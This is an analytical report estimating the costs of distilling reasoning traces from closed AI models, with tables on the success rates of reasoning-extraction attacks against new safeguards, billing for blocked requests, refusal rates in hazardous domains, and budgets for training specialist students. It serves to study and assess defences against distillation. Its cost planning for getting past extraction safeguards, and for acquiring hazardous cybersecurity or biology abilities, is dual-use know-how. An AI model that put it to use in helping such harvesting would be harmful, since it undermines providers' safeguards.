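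- **Reasoning from an earlier request:** 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra
- **Reasoning from the current request:** 22.9% before, and 0.9% after

In the cost equation, a lower success rate reduces yield. If the provider charges in full for every attempt, the price of a trace is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. A fall from 54.0% to 0.2% would raise the average number of attempts per trace from 1.9 to 500 and multiply the price by 270.

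But providers don't always charge for failures. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent requests that triggered certain safeguards, including attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking, to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, customers paid no token costs in most of these cases. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic could charge for a blocked request even when the customer received no response.

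The effect of the billing rule is easiest to see with a formula:

**Price per trace = price of a successful attempt + failed attempts per success × price of a failed attempt**

If y is the success rate, there are (1 − y) ÷ y failed attempts per success. The table assumes that a successful attempt costs 25 cents, the price of 10,000 written tokens at $25 per million. A failed attempt can cost the same 25 cents, half a cent if the provider charges only for a 1,000-token prompt, or nothing.

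| Success rate | Attempts per trace | Failures billed in full | Only the prompt billed | Failures free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.0% | 1.9 | $0.46 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 22.9% | 4.4 | $1.09 | $0.27 | $0.25 |
| 0.9% | 111 | $27.78 | $0.80 | $0.25 |
| 0.2% | 500 | $125.00 | $2.75 | $0.25 |

Collecting 1,000 traces at a 0.2% success rate would cost $125,000, $2,750 or $250, depending on how the provider bills for failed attempts. Charging for failed attempts adds very little to honest customers' bills, because Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests.

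OpenAI's test results may not match the yield of a real harvest. They are averages over many attacks, some of which may work far better than others. If one attack in 100 worked 20% of the time and the rest never worked, the average success rate would be 0.2%, but the working attack would take only five attempts per trace on average. A real harvester, especially an inexperienced one, could also do worse than OpenAI's automated attacks.

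Closing accounts adds the cost of replacing them, which the success rate doesn't capture. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation. If replacing an account cost $5 (an illustrative figure), this would add less than a cent per exchange at the 690 exchanges per account in Anthropic's February report. At the four prompts per user that OpenAI saw in July, it would add $1.25 per prompt, which is probably more than the tokens cost. The July count covers only two days, so the harvesters may have planned to use each account for longer.

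The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected harvesters. The harvester pays for a trace and may not realise that it is bad. This adds costs later, through extra checking or a failed training run. In the equation, it raises B and R and lowers the yield.

### Why 99% less data doesn't mean a hundredfold price

A harvest can shrink because of fewer attempts, a lower yield or both. Only a lower yield raises the token cost of each trace. The table shows three ways a harvest can shrink by 99%, with every attempt again billed at 25 cents.

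| Case | Attempts | Yield | Traces | Price per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | $0.50 |
| Lower yield | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | $50 |
| Fewer attempts | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | $0.50 |
| Both | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | $5 |

Harvesting attempts might have fallen by Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% because Anthropic closed the harvesters' accounts, because they had enough data, or because they switched to another teacher. The figure covers only the harvesting that Anthropic can measure, so the true reduction would be smaller if Anthropic missed any activity.

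Harvesters who can easily switch to another teacher model will do so long before they pay $50 for a trace. A small rise in the price of Claude's reasoning could therefore greatly reduce how much they take from Claude, with little effect on their total spending. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, so at least one harvester could change teachers quickly.

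For general mathematics and coding, harvesters can use open-weight teachers or free public traces instead of a closed model's traces, which limits how much a closed provider's defences can raise their costs. They can also use the summaries and final answers that a closed model still displays, although OpenAI found exact traces generally more useful in cybersecurity. The high prices in these tables matter most when only one closed model has the ability the harvester wants.

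## What a specialist or hazardous domain adds to the bill

Anyone training a student model in mathematics or code can start with free questions, answers that a program can check, and a choice of teacher models. A specialist subject may lack some or all of these. The table shows how that affects the terms of the cost equation.

| What changes | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Few ready-made questions exist | A (prompts) | Someone has to search for questions or write them |
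| No program can check the answers | B and E (curation and evaluation) | A model or a person has to read the traces, and later the student's answers |
| The teacher refuses some requests | y (yield) | Fewer queries become traces, and some prompts go to waste |
| Published recipes may not fit | R (training runs) | More trial runs |
| The target is narrow | K (kept traces) | Fewer traces may be enough |

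Only the last change lowers the bill.

### Finding specialist questions, or writing them

A large public collection may hold few usable questions. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes a training set drawn from Finance-Instruct-500K, a collection of financial questions and answers. After checking the language and removing near-duplicates, the developers had 287,572 examples. Dropping simple labelling tasks left 214,323. Only 37% of those passed a classifier that checked whether they were about finance. Stricter filters, including one for questions that make sense on their own, left 4,475 examples, or 1.6% of the 287,572.

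That yield is close to s1's 1.7%, but most of these filters can run before the teacher generates any traces. At the 4.4 cents per trace used earlier, traces for the final 4,475 questions would cost about $200, compared with $12,700 for the whole pool.

AI models can also write the questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that writing and checking 199 test questions on personal finance this way cost $48.67, and 685 on corporate finance cost $181.96. That is about 25 cents per question, nearly six times the price of a trace. The developers removed 13% of the corporate finance questions as duplicates, compared with 7% of the personal finance questions. If that is typical, the cost per new question rises slightly as a set grows.

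Questions from human experts cost far more, and reviewers reject many of them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had biologists with PhDs submit more than 100 protocols, with questions attached, for a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Only 52 protocols passed review. If an expert takes an hour per question at $100 an hour, and reviewers reject half, each accepted question costs $200. The hour and the pay are assumptions, and the expert costs below depend on them.

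### Checking answers without an answer key

Guha and colleagues found that discarding wrong answers did little for small students in mathematics and code. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which presents a model that looks for security flaws in software, treated its subject as different. It dropped every trace with a wrong answer and every trace of 32,000 tokens or more, which greatly reduced the number of usable traces. It also had the teachers summarise their own reasoning, which added queries.

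Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. *DREA* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that searches whole code repositories for flaws. The system used about 1.7 million tokens when it missed a flaw, 37% more than when it found one. If half of a teacher's attempts failed and each failure cost 37% more than a success, each kept trace would cost 2.37 times as much as one successful attempt, instead of twice as much. The t in the cost equation therefore has to be the average over all queries, including failures.

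The size of these attempts matters more than the ratio. At $3 per million tokens read, 1.7 million tokens cost about $5, more than 100 times the price of an ordinary reasoning trace. Discounts for rereading stored text would lower that cost.

When there is no answer key, developers often use another model as the judge. For *Fin-R1* (2025), a finance model, a judge rated the teacher's reasoning on seven criteria, including internal consistency and relevance to the task. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) describes a 318,000-example training set made using two judges, one for the final answer and a larger one for logic and facts. Reading an 11,600-token trace and writing a short verdict costs 0.2 cents at GPT-4o-mini's prices and 3.8 cents at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. So a good judge costs almost as much as the trace, and it may make the same mistakes as the teacher.

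Review by a human expert costs much more still. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model broke 1,389 court decisions into 59,771 dataset entries, and a legal expert reviewed each one. At ten seconds per entry, the review would take 166 hours and cost $16,600 at the assumed rate, or $12 per decision.

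The next table combines these prices for one trace, assuming an expert needs ten minutes to grade an answer. The last two columns show the effect of collecting 16 answers per question, as Guha and colleagues did.

| Who writes and who checks | Question | Trace | Check | Total, one answer per question | Total, 16 answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, checked by a program | Free | 4.4 cents | Almost free | 4.4 cents | 4.4 cents |
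| AI model writes, another judges | 25 cents | 4.4 cents | 3.8 cents | 33 cents | 10 cents |
| Expert writes, expert grades | $200 | 4.4 cents | $16.67 | $217 | $29 |

Asking each question 16 times cuts most of the per-trace cost of writing questions, but none of the per-trace cost of grading. When experts do the writing and grading, the teacher model's token charges are a tiny share of the total, so token discounts make hardly any difference.

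Expert grading can also make evaluation expensive. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports 405 experiments on legal tasks that took about 165,000 API calls and cost $61.88, or about 15 cents per experiment. Having an expert grade 200 written answers from each of five trial student models, at ten minutes an answer, would cost $16,700.

### Refusals waste prompts as well as tokens

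A refusal lowers the yield just as a failed attempt to extract reasoning does, and the refusal rate depends heavily on the subject. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 refused 0.7% of the time on their security tests, while OpenAI's open-weight models always refused one set of questions about biological threats. A 0.7% refusal rate barely changes the price of a trace, but a model that refuses every question yields no traces.

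The table shows the rates in between. It assumes that a full response costs 25 cents, a refusal costs half a cent, and a refused prompt yields nothing usable.

| Refusal rate | Requests per response | Teacher's charge | Prompts, if a model writes them | Prompts, if an expert writes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.007 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $201 |
| 50% | 2 | $0.26 | $0.50 | $400 |
| 90% | 10 | $0.30 | $2.50 | $2,000 |

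When the model refuses a request, losing the prompt matters more than losing the tokens. The refused requests are also the ones closest to the hazardous subject, so the remaining traces may cover it poorly even when there are plenty of them.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking outputs can still increase its hazardous capabilities. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't necessarily keep a subject out of reach.

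### What an exact trace is worth

The value of an exact trace depends on how much worse a student does when trained on the summaries that closed teachers show. OpenAI tested this in an experiment published in November. An "Astra-class" teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that users see and one on the full reasoning, and gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

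The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). They were measured at the highest limit on the student's output, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces | Difference |
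|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

Exact traces gave better results than summaries in all four comparisons, but reinforcement learning made a bigger difference. On both tests, the student trained on summaries with reinforcement learning scored higher than the student trained on exact traces alone. Someone who can get only summaries can therefore make up much of the loss by paying for more training.

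Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that after reinforcement learning, data easy to get from current APIs can improve a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces. OpenAI still found a gap of 8 to 10 points after a light round of reinforcement learning. A longer round might have narrowed the gap or left it unchanged.

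The result also reversed when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. Exact traces are therefore worth most to someone who can also afford long runs of the finished model, a cost outside the training bill.

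日本時事新聞 gives no trace count, student size or training cost, so these scores can't be converted into dollars per point. In the OpenThoughts results, 8.3 times as many traces added 20 points on AIME24, which suggests, very roughly, that 10 points would take about three times as many. If security scores rose with data at the same rate, one exact trace would be worth about three summaries. Exact traces would then have been good value before OpenAI's new safeguards, when each took about two attempts, but almost nobody would buy one at more than 100 attempts, all billed in full.

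That guess applies a result from mathematics to security, and extra summaries might never close the gap. The experiment used only one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI, which hides its models' reasoning, has an interest in showing that hiding it works. OpenAI plans to repeat the test with other students and procedures.

### OpenAI's worst-case study and its seven-figure budget

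In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make them in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the subject and a large computing budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours", but could not have built a model of that quality from scratch.

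One million dollars buys about 333,000 GPU-hours at $3 each, enough for 36 of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning runs. It is also more than 2,000 times the $450 quoted for Sky-T1. The $1 million covers only computing, and it represents what a hypothetical attacker could afford, not what OpenAI spent.

Wallace and colleagues treat expertise as a separate limit. They say that building some of the biology datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has, and that collecting data for advanced abilities needs careful work by specialists. They describe their own data as fairly small and incomplete, even though they had OpenAI's resources.

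The tuned models improved in biology but on average stayed below o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either area.

Fine-tuning the model on a stronger OpenAI model's successful security runs, a form of distillation, did not improve it. The model failed mostly because of weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which a narrow set of traces may not fix. The November 2026 experiment used a much stronger teacher and found gains, so the earlier failure may have been specific to those models. The 2025 scores are also a poor guide to how well today's open-weight models would perform after the same fine-tuning,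 though the list of resources is probably less outdated.

These costs cover only producing a tuned model. They exclude the materials, skills and time needed for any real harm, and a test score doesn't establish what a person could do with the model.

### Fewer traces at a higher price

The argument that a narrow target is cheaper is based on how few traces some projects needed. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a software flaw detector trained on 1,000 functions (short sections of a program), each with seven written explanations. Generating all 7,000 explanations cost $262.30 with GPT-5.4, or an estimated $38.15 with an open-weight model. Training took 0.652 GPU-hours per pass over the data. At an assumed $1 per hour for the smaller GPU used, five passes would cost about $3, so a figure for the final training run alone would omit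 nearly 99% of the GPT-5.4 version's bill.

In law, the court-opinion student overtook its teacher with 4,020 traces. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which covers a model for Japanese law, reports that gains from training on the model's own answers levelled off early, with 877 answers doing no better than about one-sixth as many. The project also paid for a dataset of 15,000 synthetic examples and a training run that made every measure worse, because the short answers trained the model to stop reasoning. On one exam, its score fell from 105 to 70.

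Other specialist developers have used far more data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco security model trained on about two million examples written with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 26.8% of them, or about 536,000, were about security. At $3.50 per million tokens and a guessed 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per example, the whole set would cost $14,000 to $70,000 and the security part $3,800 to $19,000. The model matched one with nine times as many parameters on a test of threat knowledge. But Cisco wanted a general assistant for security work, a much broader target than one ability.

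The narrow target is cheaper only if the number of traces needed falls by a larger factor than the price per trace rises. 100,000 ordinary traces cost $4,400, and the table shows how many specialist traces the same money buys at the prices above.

| Who writes and who checks | Traces for $4,400, one answer per question | Traces for $4,400, 16 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions, checked by a program | 100,000 | 100,000 |
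| AI model writes, another judges | 13,000 | 45,000 |
| Expert writes, expert grades | 20 | 150 |

A narrow target is probably cheaper if a program or a model can check the answers, since the successful small projects used a few thousand traces. It is almost certainly more expensive if experts have to write and grade everything. Even 1,000 traces would cost $29,000 with 16 answers per question.

Cost estimates for hazardous subjects depend most on the expert rates, which are assumptions, and on the refusal rate a harvester would face, which outsiders don't know. A developer can skip the experts and bring the cost back to a few cents a trace, but then has no reliable way to tell whether the student's answers are right.

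## The full budget at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 traces

The budgets below are for fine-tuning a student with 32 billion parameters in a specialist subject that has no ready-made set of traces. They are original estimates, not spending reported by developers. They combine public prices, which are available for most terms in the cost equation, with the projects described earlier, which show roughly how many tokens, GPU-hours and test questions a student needs. They cover only supervised fine-tuning, and a long round of reinforcement learning could add hundreds of thousands of dollars.

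### Prices in late 2026

A reasoning model takes a short question and generates thousands of tokens, so the output price matters most. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The price of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, comes instead from a weblog post by Willison (2026).

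| Teacher | Weights | Date of price | Output price per million tokens | Batch or off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 1 December | $40 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 21 November | $40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 1 December | $20 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 1 December | $20 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 1 December | $10 | $5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 21 November | $10 | $5 |
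| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 30 November | $3.75 | $1.88 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 27 July | $15 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 8 September | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 8 September | $1.32 | $0.66 |

A batch request waits in a queue and costs half as much as an immediate one. OpenAI's *Pricing*, a list from September, shows the same discount on its older models, and DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours. Harvesting rarely needs immediate answers, so many developers could pay the lower price.

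Companies that host the same open-weight model tend to charge the same prices. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the same two prices as DeepSeek, and most of the seven companies that offered Kimi K3 in July matched Moonshot's prices. Tencent Cloud sells other open-weight models for less than Kimi K3, including GLM-5.2 at $4.40 and MiniMax-M3 at $1.20.

GPU prices are harder to establish. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures for the same week in October, one based on completed rentals and the other on advertised rates. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports the September prices from the trading platform Ornn. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October) gives Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of time.

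| GPU | Measure | Date | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed rentals | Mid-October | $2.74 |
| H100 | Median of 36 advertised rates | Mid-October | $3.53 |
| H100 | Ornn | 7 September | $3.28 |
| H100 | Amazon, prepaid | October | $5.97 |
| H200 | Ornn | 7 September | $4.56 |
| B200 | Ornn | 7 September | $6.75 |

GPUs normally get cheaper as they age, but the H100, which went on sale in 2022, has become more expensive. Ornn's price rose 22% in the month to 7 September, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise earlier in the year. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price for the latest generation of chips also rose, from $2.12 to $5.45 in the two years to November, though the mix of chips on offer changed too. At Ornn's prices, a B200 saves money only if it does more than twice as much work per hour as an H100.

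Managed fine-tuning, in which a company runs the training for its customers, can cost much more than renting GPUs. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. At those rates, one pass over 10,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each would cost $2,500 for GPT-4.1 or $500 for GPT-4.1 mini. The same pass would cost about $95 for the 32-billion-parameter student on rented H100s. OpenAI's customers also never receive the model's parameters, and the service is closed to new users. The budgets therefore use rented GPUs.

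The middle case assumes traces of 10,000 tokens, the average per example in the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. The OpenThoughts traces averaged 11,600. The low case uses 5,000, the average in the first s1 training set, and the high case uses 20,000, the average for the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

The same price can also serve as an estimate for an agent's trace. The software-repair session described earlier used 184,000 input tokens and 4,300 output tokens, which would cost 82 cents at Opus 5.5's full prices. But Anthropic now charges only 5% of the input price when Opus 5.5 rereads stored text, which lowers the session's cost to about 21 cents, almost the same as a 10,000-token reasoning trace.

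### The 10,000-trace case, step by step

The middle case assumes that half of the teacher's responses are good enough to keep and that the teacher costs $20 per million output tokens. That is the standard price of Opus 5.5 and the batch price of Fable 5.2.

**Traces.** The developer needs 10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 20,000 queries. At 10,000 billed tokens each, they produce 200 million tokens, which cost $4,000 at $20 per million. The questions would add about $40 if they averaged 500 tokens.

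**Prompts.** An AI model writes the questions for 25 cents each, the price in the financial test sets described earlier. The developer asks each question four times, so 20,000 queries require 5,000 questions, which cost $1,250 to write.

**Curation.** Sonnet 5.5 judges every response. For each one, it reads 10,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes a 200-token verdict at $10 per million. That costs 2.2 cents per response, or $440 for all 20,000 responses.

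**Training.** Five passes over 10,000 traces of 10,000 tokens make 500 million training tokens. The standard rule gives the computation:

6 × 32 billion × 500 million = 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 20% of an H100's peak speed, the run takes:

9.6 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.20 × 3,600) = 135 GPU-hours

At the median advertised price of $3.53, the final run costs $476.

The 20% utilisation figure is based on the two runs with measured times. s1's utilisation was about 18%, as calculated earlier. For Sky-T1, assuming 5,000 tokens per example, the rule gives 27.5 GPU-hours at 50% utilisation. The run took 152 GPU-hours, which implies 9% utilisation. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, Sky-T1's utilisation would be about 18%, the same as s1's.

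Scaling up from s1 gives 147 GPU-hours for the 10,000-trace run, and scaling up from Sky-T1 gives 298. The real figure could easily be twice the middle estimate of 135, but the run would still cost less than $1,100.

**Failed runs and evaluation.** Applying the middle multiplier of five for failed runs and testing brings the GPU bill to $2,380. In the Olmo 3 project, about three-quarters of this kind of spending went to training runs and the rest to evaluation and related work. A simple four-to-one split gives $1,904 for training and $476 for testing. An expert also grades 200 of the student model's answers, at ten minutes each and $100 an hour, which adds $3,333.

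**Staff.** Three months of one person's time at $10,000 a month costs $30,000.

| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | $4,000 | 10% |
| Prompts and curation | $1,690 | 4% |
| All training runs | $1,904 | 5% |
| Evaluation | $3,809 | 9% |
| Staff | $30,000 | 72% |
| **Total** | **$41,403** | |

If the developer announced only the cost of the final run, the figure would be $476, close to the $450 that NovaSky reported for Sky-T1.

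The calculation slightly overstates the cost of training and curation for a closed teacher, because the judge and the student would process only the teacher's summaries, which are shorter than full traces.

### Low, middle and high totals

In the low case, the developer copies a published recipe in a subject where the questions are public and a program can check the answers. In the high case, the teacher refuses or fails most of the time, and the developer has to work out much of the recipe.

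| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Billed tokens per query | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Teacher's output price per million | $5 | $20 | $40 |
| Questions | Public and free | 25 cents each, asked four times | 25 cents each, asked once |
| Model that checks responses | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| GPU utilisation | 50% | 20% | 10% |
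| Price per GPU-hour | $2.74 | $3.53 | $5.97 |
| Multiplier for failed runs and testing | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Answers an expert grades | None | 200 | 1,000 |
| Staff months at the four trace counts | 0.5, 1, 2, 6 | 2, 3, 6, 24 | 6, 12, 24, 60 |

When the final run costs less than $100, the budget uses the flat $1,000 allowance for training and testing instead of the multiplier. The staff months are the weakest assumption because they are guesses about how the work grows with dataset size. No project described earlier recorded its staff's hours.

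| Traces kept | Case | Traces | Prompts and curation | All training runs | Evaluation | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low | $31 | $1 | $800 | $200 | $5,000 | **$6,000** |
| 1,000 | Middle | $400 | $170 | $800 | $3,500 | $20,000 | **$24,900** |
| 1,000 | High | $4,000 | $2,100 | $2,600 | $17,300 | $60,000 | **$86,000** |
| 10,000 | Low | $310 | $8 | $800 | $200 | $10,000 | **$11,300** |
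| 10,000 | Middle | $4,000 | $1,700 | $1,900 | $3,800 | $30,000 | **$41,400** |
| 10,000 | High | $40,000 | $20,900 | $25,800 | $23,100 | $120,000 | **$230,000** |
| 100,000 | Low | $3,100 | $75 | $890 | $220 | $20,000 | **$24,300** |
| 100,000 | Middle | $40,000 | $16,900 | $19,000 | $8,100 | $60,000 | **$144,000** |
| 100,000 | High | $400,000 | $209,000 | $258,000 | $81,000 | $240,000 | **$1.2 million** |
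| 1,000,000 | Low | $31,000 | $750 | $8,900 | $2,200 | $60,000 | **$103,000** |
| 1,000,000 | Middle | $400,000 | $169,000 | $190,000 | $51,000 | $240,000 | **$1.05 million** |
| 1,000,000 | High | $4 million | $2.1 million | $2.6 million | $661,000 | $600,000 | **$9.9 million** |

The low and high totals are close to extremes, because the low one makes only favorable assumptions and the high one only unfavorable ones. A real project would probably see a mix. The high training figure for a million traces is especially doubtful, since few developers would run a job that size eight times. They would test settings on smaller sets of traces first, much as the Olmo team tested settings on smaller models.

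The budget could exceed the high case, which includes no expert-written questions or expert checking of the training traces. Expert writing and grading, estimated earlier at $29 per trace, would cost $290,000 for 10,000 traces and $29 million for a million.

### How far the total exceeds the final run

The table compares the middle totals with the cost of the final run alone.

| Traces kept | Final run | Full cost | Full cost ÷ final run | The same ratio without staff | Largest item |
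|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $48 | $24,900 | 520 | 103 | Staff, 80% |
| 10,000 | $476 | $41,400 | 87 | 24 | Staff, 72% |
| 100,000 | $4,760 | $144,000 | 30 | 18 | Staff, 42% |
| 1,000,000 | $47,600 | $1.05 million | 22 | 17 | Traces, 38% |

A developer has to build a working pipeline and test the student whether the dataset has 1,000 traces or 100,000, and these costs grow slowly as the dataset gets larger. Quoting only the cost of the final run is therefore most misleading for the smallest projects, which produced the famous $50 and $450 claims.

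Excluding staff costs, evaluation is the largest item at 1,000 traces because of the expert's grading. Traces are narrowly the largest at 10,000 and make up nearly half of the non-staff total at 100,000 and 1,000,000. GPU time for training is the largest item in only two of the twelve budgets, the low cases at 1,000 and 10,000 traces, and only if the developer's own time counts as free.

### Using an open-weight teacher

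The next table reprices the traces, keeping the yields and lengths the same. The low case uses DeepSeek V4 Flash at its off-peak price, the middle case uses V4 Pro at its peak price, and the high case uses Kimi K3.

| Traces kept | Low | Middle | High | Change in the middle total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4 | $79 | $1,500 | −1% |
| 10,000 | $41 | $790 | $15,000 | −8% |
| 100,000 | $410 | $7,900 | $150,000 | −22% |
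| 1,000,000 | $4,100 | $79,000 | $1.5 million | −31% |

An open-weight teacher cuts the middle trace bill by 80%, but that barely changes the total for a small project.

Running the teacher on rented GPUs may not save any more money. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 893 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 12 GPUs. H100s usually come in machines of eight, so a developer would probably rent 16, at about $56 an hour. At DeepSeek's peak price, $56 buys 14 million output tokens. To match that price, the rented machines would have to generate almost 4,000 tokens per second without a break.

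An attacker mainly gives up the closed models' lead, which is now small on general tests. In October, Willison noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot had promised to release the weights within two weeks.

Closed models can quickly regain their lead, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scores 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. An attacker who wants an ability found only in the latest closed models may have to wait until an open-weight model has it.

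Another problem is that the student may already be almost as good as the teacher. Alibaba's free Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the same index in August, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Fine-tuning a student that strong on V4 Pro's traces would add little to its general ability. It could still help in a specialist subject where V4 Pro has more knowledge, but an index of general ability can't measure that gain.

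### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how much the middle total rises when one assumption gets worse by a factor of two.

| Change | 1,000 traces | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield falls from 50% to 25% | +2% | +14% | +40% | +54% |
| Traces are twice as long | +2% | +16% | +47% | +65% |
| Teacher's price doubles | +2% | +10% | +28% | +38% |
| Staff time doubles | +80% | +72% | +42% | +23% |

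For a project with up to 10,000 traces, an extra month or two of work affects the budget more than anything the teacher model's owner charges. At 100,000 traces and above, trace length has the largest effect because longer traces raise the cost of harvesting, judging and training. Doubling the price of GPUs would add about 6% to the budget at 10,000 traces and 23% at a million.

The 70% to 90% discounts reported for resold access would cut the total cost of 10,000 traces by only 7% to 9%, but that of a million traces by 27% to 34%, so they mostly help large harvesters.

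Yield is the only assumption that could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. In the 10,000-trace case, the traces would cost as much as the staff if the yield fell to about 7%. They would cost $1 million at the 0.2% success rate from OpenAI's tests of its new safeguards, if the provider billed every attempt in full.

Billing rules limit some of these losses. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return a valid response, so a technical error usually costs nothing. But since 13 November, it has also charged for Gemini 4 responses over 32,000 tokens when the request times out. A refusal probably counts as a valid response, so the customer would pay for it.

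### What different actors could afford

The next table leaves out wages and the expert's grading fee, because an individual or a group of volunteers may work for nothing. It shows only what the developer would have to pay for computing and model use.

| Traces kept | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $9,300 |
| 10,000 | $1,300 | $8,100 | $93,000 |
| 100,000 | $4,300 | $81,000 | $931,000 |
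| 1,000,000 | $43,000 | $807,000 | $9.3 million |

**An individual with $10,000** could pay for 10,000 traces in the middle case, 100,000 in the low case and only 1,000 in the high case. In the middle case, this person would also have to work unpaid for three months and know the subject well enough to grade the answers.

**A small group with $100,000** could pay for 100,000 traces on the middle assumptions if its members did all the work. If the group had to pay wages and an expert's fees, the money would cover 10,000 traces but not 100,000.

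**A company** could afford any of the middle budgets. The middle budget for a million traces, $1.05 million, is less than 1% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. The high budget, $9.9 million, is 7% of that spending.

The $10,000 and $100,000 budgets are illustrative, since attackers' resources vary widely. OpenAI's worst-case study of its open-weight models assumed a much richer attacker, who could spend seven figures on GPU time alone. In the middle case, GPU time for a million traces comes to about $238,000, so that attacker could also afford extensive reinforcement learning.

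### Is money really the limit?

An attacker may be more likely to run short of access, good prompts, reliable checking or skill than of money, in which case these totals don't measure the main obstacle. The budgets partly support this. If 10,000 traces cost about $8,000 in cash, the price alone would stop few determined people in a rich country.

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, under a "Trusted Access" programme that requires customers to get the company's approval. The list price is $100 per million output tokens, so harvesting 10,000 traces would cost $20,000 on the middle assumptions. A small group could pay that, but it would still need approval.

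According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2's safeguards send many cybersecurity and biology questions to weaker models, normally Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An attacker who pays Fable's price for a large harvest in these subjects could therefore get many traces from a weaker teacher. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme.

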